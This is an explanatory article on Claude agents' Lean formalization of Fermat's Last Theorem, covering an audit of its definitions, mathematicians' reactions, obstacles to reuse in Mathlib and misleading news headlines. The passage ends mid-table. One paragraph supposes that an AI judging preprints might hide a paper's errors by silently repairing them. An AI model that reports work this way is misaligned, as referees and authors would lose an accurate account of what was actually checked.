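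The argument also fails for 5 and 7, where the fractions are 1/3 and 1/2. It would work for 11, where the fraction is 5/6. For every prime from 17 onwards, the fraction is greater than 1, so its numerator is too, and the argument works.

For the remaining primes, there is an older proof by Ernst Kummer, who showed in the 19th century that Fermat's Last Theorem holds for all regular primes. Alex Best, Christopher Birkbeck, Riccardo Brasca, Eric Rodriguez and others have formalized that proof in Lean. Kummer split aᵖ + bᵖ into p factors using the complex pth roots of 1. In the larger number system that contains these roots, a number may factor into primes in more than one way, which breaks the simplest version of the argument. The class number measures how badly unique factorization fails. A prime p is regular if it does not divide the class number of this number system, and Kummer could repair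 the argument for these primes.

The smallest irregular prime is 37, whose class number is 37. Every odd prime below it is regular, so the older formalization covers 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and both arguments apply from 17 to 31. Readers don't have to trust that the two arguments together cover every exponent, because the final theorem is about every n from 3 upwards and Lean would have rejected a proof that left one out.

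### What the intermediate theorems say

The comparator checks only the statement at the top of the project. It doesn't show whether the theorem that Claude's code attributes to Ribet, for example, is the one Ribet proved. Justin Asher looked into this and published an audit on 6 September.

Asher used AI agents in two passes on a fixed snapshot of the repository. One agent compared the statements and constructions in a selected part of a paper with the Lean code and reported where they agreed and differed. A second agent checked that report against both the paper and the code, to challenge apparent mismatches and look for declarations the first agent had overlooked. Some of the published comparisons include the second agent's corrections.

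Asher found that the code follows the broad strategy of the 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, but that individual results often differ from their counterparts in the literature. Some cover only Frey curves, while the paper covers a wider class. Others use a different definition, which can make it hard to tell how the two versions correspond.

The most important example is the word "modular". In the 1995 exposition, an elliptic curve is modular if there is a nonconstant map to it from a certain modular curve, or if it meets one of two equivalent geometric conditions. The Lean definition compares numbers instead. For each prime p, the number a_p is p + 1 minus the number of solutions of the curve's equation modulo p, including one point at infinity. The curve is modular if a single modular form has a_p as its pth coefficient for every prime p that does not divide the form's level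 (a whole number attached to the form) and at which the curve behaves well.

Getting from matching numbers to a map between curves requires a further theorem, which Asher's audit did not find in the code. Number theorists have had such a theorem since Faltings's work in the 1980s. Claude's proof apparently does not need it, because the later steps can work with the coefficients directly.

A similar difference affects the Frey curve's mod p representation. The exposition requires this representation to come from a modular form. Claude's definition requires only that the form's coefficients be congruent to the Frey curve's numbers a_ℓ, modulo a prime ideal above p, for suitable primes ℓ. Asher could not prove in Lean that the second condition implies the first. A standard argument for this is that when p is greater than 2, these numbers completely determine an irreducible two-dimensional representation.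 Claude went through much the same argument in its reasoning on the seventh day of the run, while planning a related proof.

None of the differences that Asher investigated turned out to be a mathematical error in the literature or the Lean code. The audit covered only selected results, and AI agents carried out both passes, so both passes may have missed the same things. Asher also reports that the audit did not locate a connecting theorem, but the code may still contain one.

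Unusual definitions don't threaten the final theorem, because its statement doesn't mention modularity. The agents could not have derived a contradiction from Claude's definition of "modular" if it had been too weak, or proved that the Frey curve satisfies it if it had been too strong. The definitions do matter to anyone who wants to use the intermediate results for another purpose. Anthropic warns in its documentation against citing its versions of the theorems by Ribet, Wiles, Mazur, and Langlands and Tunnell as formalizations of the general theorems.

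## What other mathematicians said

*Nature* published an article about Claude's proof on 7 September, three days after Anthropic's announcement. In it, Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, discussed the size of the proof, and Freddie Manners, a mathematician at the University of California San Diego, discussed what a machine that checks proofs could do for new papers. 张 (2026) relayed both comments in *AI仅用11天完成费马大定理形式化证明，数学证明进入机器验证时代？*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Two bloggers, David H. Bailey and Lance Fortnow, gave their reactions on 9 September and had opposite impressions of how the field had taken the news.

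### Thirteen million lines

Kontorovich was stunned that a machine could turn the work of human mathematicians into a watertight proof 13 million lines long.

Kontorovich knows how slowly formalization usually goes. He designed the blueprint for a Lean formalization of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that volunteers, including software engineers with a few free hours on weekends, had been proving its parts one by one. Participants in a workshop he led then spent five eight-hour days on the remaining parts, and he added the last step himself. He and Terence Tao of UCLA also worked for 18 months on a stronger version of the theorem, until Math Inc. announced in September 2025 that its AI program had finished it in three weeks. Although Kontorovich had already seen an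 AI system overtake one of his own projects, Claude's proof still amazed him. He sits on the strategic advisory board of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, so he isn't a neutral observer of it.

The line count alone is a poor reason for amazement. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the complexity theorist Fortnow mentions a more useful measure, the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Buzzard estimates that the full human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages, which is 80,000 to 120,000 lines at 40 lines a page. Claude's proof has about 10.5 million lines without its boilerplate, so the factor is very roughly 90 to 130.

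Fortnow suspects that the factor is very large in his own field, computational complexity. One of his readers pointed to three recent formalizations in that field, written with the help of language models, with factors of around 1,000. Another reader, citing a largely AI-written library, thought that using AI affects the length of the code much more than the subject does. If so, some of the 13 million lines reflect how Claude writes Lean, and a more concise author could have written far fewer. That author would still have had to prove everything the argument needs from those thousands of pages, which is more impressive than the number of lines.

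### Whether the result came as a shock

Bailey (2026) wrote in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* that the result had "shocked the mathematical community" and startled researchers who had not expected it in the foreseeable future. Fortnow wrote on the same day that the result had "hardly caused a stir".

Bailey and Fortnow disagree about how mathematicians reacted, and neither offers much evidence. Bailey names no researcher who was startled. He quotes Buzzard's statement to Anthropic, which is full of praise but doesn't mention surprise. Fortnow gives his impression in half a sentence, written one day after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. A machine check of a 31-year-old proof was bound to look small next to that. Fortnow mentions Fermat to illustrate how routine Lean has become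 now that AI can generate the code.

Bailey's description of what experts had expected is better supported. It fits what Buzzard was saying in April, though Buzzard had changed his mind by the time Claude's run began. 张 also reports that Buzzard originally thought the job would take ten years, and that the planning document for his project runs to 86 pages.

Bailey also exaggerates the contrast. He writes that Buzzard's team had started "just a few weeks ago" on a task expected to take at least five years. The project began in 2024, and five years is the length of a grant for only part of the proof.

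The Hacker News thread that jlebar started shows how some informed lay readers responded. One of the first commenters called the work impressive and said that Buzzard's group "got scooped". Others replied by quoting Buzzard, and one thought he had taken it in good spirit. Much of the later discussion was about money, especially whether the price of one proof should include the billions spent on building the model, which is more a choice about accounting than a question of fact.

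### Kepler and sphere packing

Bailey and 张 both compare the work with the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges. In the early 1990s, Thomas Hales realized he could settle it by minimizing a function of 150 variables. In 1998, he and his graduate student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof consisting of 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of computer code, data and results.

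After four years, the panel reviewing Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture said only that it was 99% certain the proof was correct. The *Annals of Mathematics* hesitated before accepting the paper. Hales responded with Flyspeck, a collaborative project to verify the whole proof with proof-checking software. It ran from 2003 to 2014 and used HOL Light and Isabelle, two proof assistants that predate Lean.

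The difference between Flyspeck's eleven years and Claude's eleven days is weak evidence about Claude in particular. The Flyspeck team had no AI agents, used older software, and had to verify a huge computation as well as a written argument. The reasons for the two projects also differed. Reviewers couldn't quite vouch for Hales's proof, so the formalization settled a real doubt, while number theorists had no comparable doubt about Wiles's proof.

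Computational Complexity lists the motives behind several formalization projects. Hales wanted to convince the world that his proof was right, and Peter Scholze wanted to be sure of a difficult theorem of his own. Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot formalized Scholze's perfectoid spaces to show that Lean could handle modern mathematical objects. Tao organized the formalization of a theorem he had just proved with Manners, Timothy Gowers and Ben Green, to show that it could be done. Claude's proof most resembles the perfectoid spaces project and Tao's, where the mathematics was not in serious doubt and people wanted to learn what the tools could do.

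The formalization of Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing theorems is a closer comparison for speed, because it also used recent AI. Viazovska, a Fields medalist, found the densest way to pack balls in 8 dimensions and then, with colleagues, in 24. 张 reports that an AI-assisted effort finished verifying these results by computer in February 2026, though Buzzard dated the 24-dimensional part to March. Buzzard's rough estimate was that Fermat's Last Theorem might be ten times harder to formalize. If he is right, AI systems progressed to a problem ten times harder in about six months.

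### Judging a preprint

Manners imagined a kind of magic that would take a preprint, a paper posted online before review, and either confirm its proof or point to the mistake. He thought this would be extremely valuable. Checking a proof can currently take a long time. 张 notes that mathematicians needed about four years to understand and accept Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

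Manners has had one of his own theorems checked in Lean. With Gowers, Green and Tao, he proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets that are nearly closed under addition. More than 20 people helped Tao formalize the proof, each supplying small steps. In an interview that Bailey reprints, Tao said that he did not have to check their contributions line by line and mainly had to keep the project going in the right direction. The interview predates Claude's proof, but the role Tao describes is close to the one Peng later played with the agents.

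Manners wants a machine that can confirm correct proofs and find the errors in wrong ones. Claude's run is evidence only for the first ability, because it confirmed a proof that experts knew to be correct. The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why finding errors is a separate problem. A German prize offered in 1908 for a proof of the theorem, worth between one and two million dollars in today's money, drew 621 submissions in the first year, and all of them failed.

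Because the theorem is true, a machine judging those 621 manuscripts couldn't refute their conclusion with a counterexample. It would have to find the step that fails in each one, state it precisely, and show that it is false or doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Claude's agents did something similar when one disproved a lemma another had proposed, but an agent had already written those lemmas in Lean. An amateur's manuscript may be too vague for anyone to say what its lemmas are.

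A capable system could also mask a paper's errors by fixing them. If it replaced a broken step with a good argument of its own, it could truthfully report that the theorem was proved, and a referee might wrongly conclude that the paper was right. Claude's agents could depart from the literature without harm, but a system used to judge papers would have to report every departure.

Few journals could afford to run dozens of agents for 11 days on each submission. The Next Web highlighted a smaller project from Anthropic's announcement, in which three researchers with personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, is long established, so the project is better evidence of the cost of confirming a correct proof than of the cost of finding a mistake.

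*Nature* went further than Manners. According to 张's summary, it wrote that at the current pace AI could eventually review all of mathematics and might find errors in well-known results, and that this idea was fantasy two years ago. This is an extrapolation from one theorem with a very simple statement, and Buzzard's team had not yet managed even to state most recent *Annals* results in Lean.

A reader raised the same difficulty under Fortnow's post. Fortnow had written that people no longer need to write Lean code, any more than they need to write Python, because AI can generate it. The reader objected that unless you know Lean, you don't know what you have formalized, and that a mistake in a Python program may cause a tolerable bug, but a contradictory definition ruins everything built on it. They are mostly talking about different things, since Fortnow means writing Lean and the reader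 means understanding it. When a preprint introduces new objects, its authors may be the only people who know exactly what the definitions should say.

### How much a check is worth

Kontorovich, Bailey and Fortnow all describe the result as a formalization of existing work, and none credits Claude with discovering a proof. They therefore do not dispute the facts behind Buzzard's remark that it adds essentially nothing to mathematics. Any disagreement is about how much admiration a check of a known proof deserves.

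The Next Web is less enthusiastic and calls verification "the easier half", compared with discovery. Whoever checks a proof already has its ideas, but the labor isn't easier, at least when people do the formalizing. Hales found his proof in less than a decade, and a team then needed 11 years to formalize it. Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before his Cambridge lectures, and Buzzard first expected the formalization to take ten. Formalizing a long proof used to take so much work that few people attempted it, and Claude's agents have made that work faster.

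The Next Web also mentions Gowers, who had argued in August that the AI breakthroughs people usually quote were counterexamples, not proofs. It suggests that a complete machine-checked proof is exactly what he argued had not happened. Gowers was not responding to the Fermat result, and the result doesn't rebut his argument, which was about new mathematics. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement four days later is much more relevant to that argument.

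One Hacker News reader wrote that the truth of the theorem was never in doubt, but that Claude's proof makes it possible to produce tutorials for people. The reader thought that AI agents know a lot of mathematics but aren't good at it, so they need an outline of the proof before they can explain it properly. The reader had already posted a tutorial on the opening step, which reduces the theorem to the case that leads to the Frey curve.

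## Whether other mathematicians can use the code

Mathematicians who work in Lean would want to import definitions and theorems from Claude's proof into their own projects. Most of them get their definitions and theorems from Mathlib. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's code, most of it machine-written, is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib.

### How a result enters Mathlib

To add something to Mathlib, a contributor opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes. A server compiles the library with the changes, and the request can't go ahead until everything compiles without a "sorry". Anyone can then review the request, but only a maintainer can approve it. In *Growing mathlib*, a talk from autumn 2025, Rothgang counted 26 maintainers and 27 other reviewers for a library with 650 contributors. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* asks for many small,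 self-contained requests instead of one large one, and suggests keeping fast-moving projects in separate repositories that import Mathlib.

Lean has already checked the proofs, so reviewers focus on other questions. The Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide* lists these roughly from easiest to hardest, starting with formatting and names. Later questions include whether the result already exists in a more general form, and whether a new definition is the best way to express the concept, a question the guide marks as very difficult.

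Vector spaces show why generality matters. Newcomers often ask why Mathlib doesn't define them separately. It defines modules, which generalize vector spaces, so every theorem about modules also applies to vector spaces. If a contributor added a separate definition, none of those theorems would apply to it until somebody proved that the two definitions agree. Everything in Mathlib also has to keep working as Lean changes, and the community sees no reason to maintain results nobody will use.

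### Why Claude's code does not fit

Claude's code, even without its boilerplate, would fill 21,000 pull requests of 500 lines each, and 500 lines is a lot for a volunteer to read in one request.

The code is also slow to compile. Based on the compile time that Xena reported, an average line takes almost four times as long as one in Mathlib. People who use Mathlib rarely notice its compile time because they download compiled files, but someone who wants a single theorem from Claude's code may have to compile everything that theorem depends on. The code is hard to browse, too. A commenter in the thread that jlebar started found that the theorem folder holds too many files for GitHub's website to show those beyond the letter A.

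Much of the code may be repetition. Besides the 29,511 theorems in the final proof, Anthropic counts about 533,000 supporting lemmas, or 18 per theorem, each local to one proof file. Prove2Me's shared graph lists theorem statements, so an agent searching it would not have found a lemma inside another agent's proof. A Hacker News commenter who had formalized mathematics with Claude Fable said that, unless stopped, it re-proves results it has already proved in other proofs. Nobody has published how often this happened in the Fermat run.

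The intermediate theorems are harder to reuse, because the agents shaped them for this one proof. On the fourth day, one agent saw that a lemma about semistable curves needed all of Ribet's theorem, which the agents had estimated in their plan at months of work. The proof used the lemma to supply a prime whose exponent in the curve's discriminant, a number computed from its equation, is not a multiple of p. The agent noticed that 2 is always such a prime for the Frey curve, because the discriminant is (abc)²ᵖ divided by 2⁸ and the exponent of 2 is therefore 8 less than a multiple of p. This shortcut is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, but it doesn't prove the lemma for other semistable curves. Mathlib's reviewers would want the general lemma, and Asher's audit found many similarly specialized results in the finished code.

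Maintaining the code would also take a lot of work. Mathlib's maintainers have to update the library for every new version of Lean. Anthropic has moved its code to a newer version once, and nearly a fifth of the proof files needed individual repairs.

### The queue and the rules on AI

Mathlib had a shortage of reviewers before Claude's proof appeared. The Next Web reported in September that Buzzard put the number of open pull requests at around 3,000, with more than 600 active in the review queue. There had been just under 2,000 open pull requests a year earlier. Mathlib's current rules don't allow AI systems to help with reviewing, and Buzzard said human reviewers were reluctant to take on AI-written code because most of it is poor.

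The Next Web concluded that none of the 13 million lines can enter Mathlib as things stand. The Lean community's written policy doesn't ban AI-written code, but contributors must disclose which tools they used, understand everything the AI wrote and vouch for all of it. Nobody can do that for Claude's code yet, because nobody has read the 13 million lines. The maintainers added that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell short of their standards "by a large margin", and that fixing this requires writing Lean by hand. A number theorist could, however, take one definition from Claude's code, rework it to be general and clear, and submit it.

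The policy had the same wording in June, and there is no sign that it changed by November. Some maintainers do want AI to help with the routine parts of reviewing. When a colleague suggested this in February, Morrison (2026) replied in *botbaki* that a tool for it already existed. *MathlibPR*, a benchmark built from the library's past pull requests, tests whether language models can tell which ones are ready to merge.

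In February, Mathlib maintainer Johan Commelin wrote in the Lean community's chat that AI code had become so easy to generate that it was unclear why people should spend time reviewing it. He saw no point in risking Mathlib's reputation on code that nobody had "battle-tested". He stressed that he was giving a personal opinion. He and Kim Morrison have also proposed a separate library called "merely true". In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman considered this the best-developed plan for diverting AI-written contributions away from Mathlib.

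### Whether anyone has built on it

The run partly supports Buzzard's remark that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. The agents proved tens of thousands of theorems using one another's work, and a badly wrong foundational definition would probably have blocked a later proof. But the agents could add or restate a lemma whenever the existing ones didn't suit them, while an outsider has to work with what they left.

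By November, the only known reuse of the code was the tutorial in the flt_for_human repository. No one seems to have announced a shorter version of the proof or a new theorem that relies on it. Two or three months is a short time for a project of this size, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that the code is unusable.

Several people in the Hacker News thread expected Anthropic to shorten the proof next, and one said that victory would come when it was concise enough for Mathlib. Another objected that a library needs the right abstractions more than concision, even if that means proving more than the original theorem required. This commenter said Mathlib had little graph theory for a long time because its contributors couldn't agree on how to define a graph. An AI system could use Lean to check every change as it shortened Claude's proof, but Lean can't determine whether a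 definition is the one other people will need.

In October, Buzzard and six others from the Lean community, including Commelin and Morrison, set out what they wanted from such projects in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They were optimistic about AI but warned that a rushed effort would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage. According to a summary by Alonso (2026), *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, they would rather throw away deficient AI-written code and redo it, with plenty of help from AI, than clean it up. They also want libraries to avoid duplication, generalize their theorems and stay compatible with every version of Lean. By those standards, the way Claude's proof was organized may be more useful to people than its code.

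These seven ask for resources for Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and other AI systems review, and they think most of mathematics could be formal within three years. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, had concluded from the Fermat result in September that people should start formalizing all known mathematics immediately. Both sides expect AI to do most of the work. They disagree mainly about whether to settle standards first, and Claude's code is evidence for the more cautious side, since it is correct but still hard for anyone else to use.

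A more reusable library appeared on 4 November, when the company Axiom released 16 million lines of Lean covering the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes this as a single library whose definitions and theorems people can import, with a tag on each Lean declaration that leads back to the original text. This is the company's account of its own product, but Axiom started from a text that mathematicians had written for others to cite, while Claude's agents only had to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

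### What is left for referees

Anthropic hopes to spare referees the checking of individual steps. A referee would still have to read the definitions and the main statement, decide whether the result is new and interesting, and judge whether the paper explains it.

Mathlib's review queue shows how much work can remain after a machine has checked the proofs. The Next Web takes it as a sign that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to reading them. But the comparison with journals is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a Mathlib reviewer has to decide whether a definition can support years of later work, while a journal referee can accept a narrow or awkwardly stated theorem if it is true and worth knowing. Machine checking should therefore save referees a larger share of their time than it saves Mathlib's reviewers.

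Some of the saving may come from AI tools that don't involve Lean. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoc at ETH Zurich, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. His chart sorts preprints by the counterexamples found to their claims. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, 39 (5.95%) had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, compared with 2 of 137 (1.46%) from August and September. With only two such papers, the second percentage is very uncertain, but the share of papers with no counterexample also rose, from 36% to 61%. If authors and reviewers use similar models, though, some errors may get past both.

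Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton doubt that machine checking addresses the real shortage, which is human attention. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof, all of which takes attention. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's release in October of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, which they call industrial pollution. Their criticism fits Claude's code better than it fits Fermat's Last Theorem itself, because mathematicians had read and absorbed the theorem's proof long before Claude formalized it, while turning the code into a shared library would take a great deal of attention.

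### Three days on three subscriptions

Few mathematicians could pay for a run like the one that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic offered its three-day formalization of Vinogradov's three primes theorem as evidence that smaller budgets can be enough. The researchers used three consumer subscriptions, all Claude Max plans, and the agents collaborated entirely through Prove2Me.

The proof uses the Hardy–Littlewood circle method, which expresses a count as an integral. For a large odd number N, let S(α) be the sum of e^(2πipα) over all primes p up to N. The number of ways to write N as an ordered sum of three primes is then the integral of S(α)³e^(−2πiNα) from 0 to 1, because each triple of primes contributes 1 if it adds up to N and 0 otherwise. S(α) can be large when α is close to a fraction with a small denominator, and these values of α supply the main part of the count. The hard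 part is to show that all the other values contribute too little to cancel it.

The theorem is serious mathematics, but its statement needs only primes and addition, and its proof consists mostly of estimates of sums and integrals. The agents didn't have to define anything like the modular curves and Jacobians in the Fermat proof. The people running the Fermat project also worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude and doesn't report how many attempts failed. DAPLab's experiment shows that consumer subscriptions can be enough to formalize a substantial theorem, but not that an ordinary mathematician could formalize one on the scale of Fermat. DAPLab has since opened Prove2Me to others, and in September the platform listed 186 formalization projects, which it calls missions.

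Evidence from outside Anthropic came within a month. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026), a mathematician at the CNRS and Sorbonne University, reported that he and his collaborators had formalized several results in two or three weeks. One was his 145-page paper with Vlad Vicol, which took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. In April, he had not expected to be formalizing his own research by the end of the year. An author knows what the definitions in his own paper should say, which removes one of the main risks of having a machine write the Lean. Two further projects, on the Navier–Stokes equations, took about 48 hours each and produced 414,000 and 208,000 lines. Together, the three formalizations are at least a third as long as Mathlib.

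## How headlines came to say that Claude had solved Fermat

Decrypt, a cryptocurrency and technology news site, credited Claude in a September headline with solving Fermat's Last Theorem. Readers who opened the article learned that Andrew Wiles had already proved it. In a sample of 16 headlines in ten languages, half use some form of "formalize" and only Decrypt's uses "solved". But other headlines implied that Claude had solved the theorem, and "solved" also appeared in the short summaries that search engines and news aggregators show.

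### One word for an argument and a file

Anthropic's announcement, "Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem", opened by presenting the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Anthropic credited Wiles with the first proof in the next paragraph and explained further down that only the verification was new. But it also wrote that "Claude completed the proof in 11 days", and someone who saw that sentence without the rest of the post could think that Claude had found the proof.

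Mathematicians use the word "proof" for an argument, and people who work in Lean also use it for the code that expresses the argument. The argument for Fermat's Last Theorem dates from the 1990s, but nobody had a complete version in code until August 2026. Anthropic's "first" applied to the code, but the only word in the opening sentence that made this clear was "computer-checked". A writer who cuts that word to save space credits Claude with Wiles's argument. DAPLab used "proof" in a third sense, for the work of producing the code, when it wrote that the proof "took 11 days".

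"Proved" is just as ambiguous. Students prove Pythagoras's theorem every year, and nobody thinks they discovered it. In that sense Claude did prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Buzzard used the verb "proves" in his first statement to Anthropic. "Solved" is harder to defend, because when a news site reports that somebody has solved a famous problem, readers assume it was still open, even though people also solve exercises that others have solved before them.

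The word "conjecture" can mislead in the same way, because mathematicians normally use it for an unproved statement. Anthropic reasonably used it for the claim Fermat wrote down around 1637. But Nature's *Anthropic AI ‘formalizes’ proof of Fermat’s last theorem in just 11 days* (2026) described Claude's work as a computer-checked proof of "the famed conjecture" in the line under the headline, and The Next Web wrote something similar. A reader who knew what a conjecture was but had never heard of Wiles would conclude that Claude had proved it first.

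### Careful headlines and awkward translations

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, was one of the most accurate headlines. It names the company, the model and the task, and "formalize proof" implies that a proof already existed. Anthropic's own title is less precise because it leaves out "proof", and formalizing a theorem could mean only writing its statement in Lean, which takes one line. In *Claude за 11 дней формализовал доказательство Великой теоремы Ферма* (2026), the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il included the word, writing that Claude had formalized the proof.

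SiliconANGLE's headline was careful, but the article under it was not. It called Claude Fable 5.1 the immediate predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, which is a model from a different company, OpenAI. It also described Buzzard as a mathematician whose work Claude had used to generate the proof. Claude did adapt some code from his project, but formalized a different version of the argument.

The full headline of Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) is 30 words long. It first attributes the claim to Anthropic, then mentions Lean, the 11 days and the intermediate theorems. The headline needs little explanation, but few editors would have room for it.

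The most explicit headline came from a forum for Korean users of PyTorch, a machine learning library. 박 (2026), in *페르마의 마지막 정리, Claude가 11일 만에 Lean으로 작성한 첫 컴퓨터 검증 증명*, called the work the first computer-verified proof and ruled out the most likely misunderstanding by adding "≠ discovery of a new proof" in brackets. The forum had used the same sign to say that Claude's August result on the Riemann hypothesis was not a proof of the hypothesis.

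In the Brazilian popular science magazine Superinteressante, Rossini (2026) warned readers in the first line under the headline that humans had already solved the problem. The headline, *Como o Claude Code formalizou o Último Teorema de Fermat*, credits Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The team built the agents' harness on Claude Code, but the mathematics came from the model.

TechRadar gave one article three headlines. On Apple News, it was *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* (Udinmwen, 2026). In a browser tab, the headline was that Claude had turned Fermat's "famous theorem" into computer-checked code. When shared on social media, it was "A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code", which is the clearest of the three because it starts from the existing proof.

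The article's search description is less accurate and calls the proof 350 years old, but that was roughly the theorem's age when Wiles proved it.

Nature and TechRadar both put "formalizes" in quotation marks. The marks identify the word as a technical term without explaining it, and some readers will take them as a sign of doubt. Bailey used "formal proof" in his headline. To most people a formal proof is a proper one, so the phrase could suggest that Wiles's proof was informal or incomplete.

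Translation made the problem worse. *Claude يصوغ مبرهنة فيرما* (2026), published in the Saudi newspaper Al Watan, took its information from the Russian site Naukatv.ru, so the story had already passed through Russian before it reached Arabic. The headline means "Claude formulates Fermat's theorem". The verb usually refers to wording or drafting, so a reader could easily think that Claude had come up with the statement. The article's opening sentence, however, makes clear that Claude put the theorem into code.

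### From "formalized" to "solved"

Nikitas (2026), in the HuffPost Greece headline *Η AI έβαλε τέλος σε έναν μαθηματικό εφιάλτη 358 ετών*, wrote that AI had put an end to a 358-year mathematical nightmare, then made the much more cautious claim that Claude had formalized the theorem. (The Greek verb for "formalized" more often means "made official".) The first claim is inconsistent with the figure of 358 years, which runs from 1637 to 1995, the year Wiles published his proof. Counting to Claude's run would give 389 years.

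Nikitas corrects the impression in the second paragraph, where he calls it an important clarification that the AI did not discover a new proof and that Wiles had found the existing one. HuffPost Greece also shows a box of AI-generated key points, with a warning that it may contain errors. Like the article itself, the box is more accurate than the headline, and it correctly describes the work as converting Wiles's existing proof into code.

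The Polish technology site Chip went further than HuffPost Greece. Kowal (2026), in *Claude zrobił to, czego nie potrafili najwięksi naukowcy*, told readers that Claude had done what the greatest scientists could not, and had dealt with Fermat's Last Theorem in a flash. The article's first paragraph, however, describes a formalization of the proof. Most readers will take the headline to refer to the generations who failed to prove the theorem. It could be defended on the ground that no human had completed the formalization, but hardly any of the greatest scientists had tried to.

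Spektrum's *Lean-Beweisprüfer* (2026), an article in a German popular science magazine, has a headline about AI verifying the theorem. Its search-engine description first explains that Buzzard had planned to formalize the theorem with £1 million and five years, then continues, "Eine KI löste das in nur 11 Tagen" ("An AI solved that in just 11 days"). "That" refers to the formalization, so the description is accurate when its sentences are read together. Anyone who quoted only the last one would have to replace "that" with a noun, and the obvious choice, "Fermat's Last Theorem", would change the claim from formalizing the theorem to solving it.

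The Next Web's headline has a similar weakness. It describes Buzzard as the man paid to "prove Fermat by hand" and reports him as saying that Claude "did it". The article explains that his grant was for formalizing part of a known proof, but in the headline "it" can only mean proving Fermat. According to The Next Web, Buzzard titled his own blog post "Anthropic has beaten me to it", but regular readers of his blog would have known that "it" meant the formalization.

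One Italian page goes from "formalized" in its headline to "solved" in its summary. The newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano had reported in a headline that Claude formalized the proof in eleven days, when the human project had expected to need ten years. *Claude formalizza in undici giorni la dimostrazione del Teorema di Fermat* (2026), on the aggregator Zazoom, reprinted that headline above a summary. The summary begins by stating that an AI "ha risolto" (has solved) Fermat's theorem in eleven days, against the ten years expected. Its next sentence calls this a discovery and dates the announcement to July, before Claude's run had started.

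The ten years come from Buzzard's original estimate for the formalization. Nobody had estimated that solving Fermat's Last Theorem would take ten years. Whoever or whatever wrote the summary kept the number from the accurate version of the story but changed the verb, so the comparison no longer makes sense.

Decrypt's case is different because its own article included the fact that Wiles had proved the theorem, so ignorance can't explain the headline. A more likely explanation is that "solved" is short and familiar, and most readers don't know what "formalized" means. In many newsrooms an editor writes the headline after the reporter has finished, so the headline and the article may be by different people. Anyone who saw only the headline, in a search result or on social media, was left with the wrong idea of who had solved the problem.

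The 16 headlines below are a sample of the coverage, so they can't show how common each verb was. None are in French, Spanish, Hindi or Japanese. Decrypt's headline is paraphrased, and ellipses mark cuts in the longer ones.

| Date (2026) | Source and language | Headline | Translation | Main verb | Credit for the earlier proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Sept. | SiliconANGLE, English | Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | | formalize | Names Wiles |
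| 6 Sept. | NEWSru.co.il, Russian | Claude за 11 дней формализовал доказательство Великой теоремы Ферма | Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days | formalized | "The proof" in the headline |
| 6 Sept. | Nikitas, HuffPost Greece, Greek | Η AI έβαλε τέλος σε έναν μαθηματικό εφιάλτη 358 ετών … επισημοποίησε το θεώρημα του Φερμά | AI put an end to a 358-year mathematical nightmare … formalized Fermat's theorem | put an end to; formalized | Names Wiles and rules out a new proof |
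| 7 Sept. | Direct Message News, English | Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem … | | formalized | Calls the work a formalization |
| 7 Sept. | Nature, English | Anthropic AI 'formalizes' proof of Fermat's last theorem in just 11 days | | formalizes | "Proof" in the headline |
| 8 Sept. | 박, PyTorch Korea, Korean | … Claude가 11일 만에 Lean으로 작성한 첫 컴퓨터 검증 증명 (≠ 새로운 증명 발견) | … first computer-verified proof, written by Claude in Lean in 11 days (≠ discovery of a new proof) | written | Names Wiles; headline rules out a new proof |
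| 9 Sept. | Bailey, English | AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | | completes | Names Wiles |
| 9 Sept. | Zazoom, from Il Fatto Quotidiano, Italian | Claude formalizza in undici giorni la dimostrazione del Teorema di Fermat … | Claude formalizes the proof of Fermat's Theorem in eleven days … | formalizes | "The proof" in the headline; "has solved" in the summary |
| 9 Sept. | Rossini, Superinteressante, Portuguese | Como o Claude Code formalizou o Último Teorema de Fermat | How Claude Code formalized Fermat's Last Theorem | formalized | First line credits humans |
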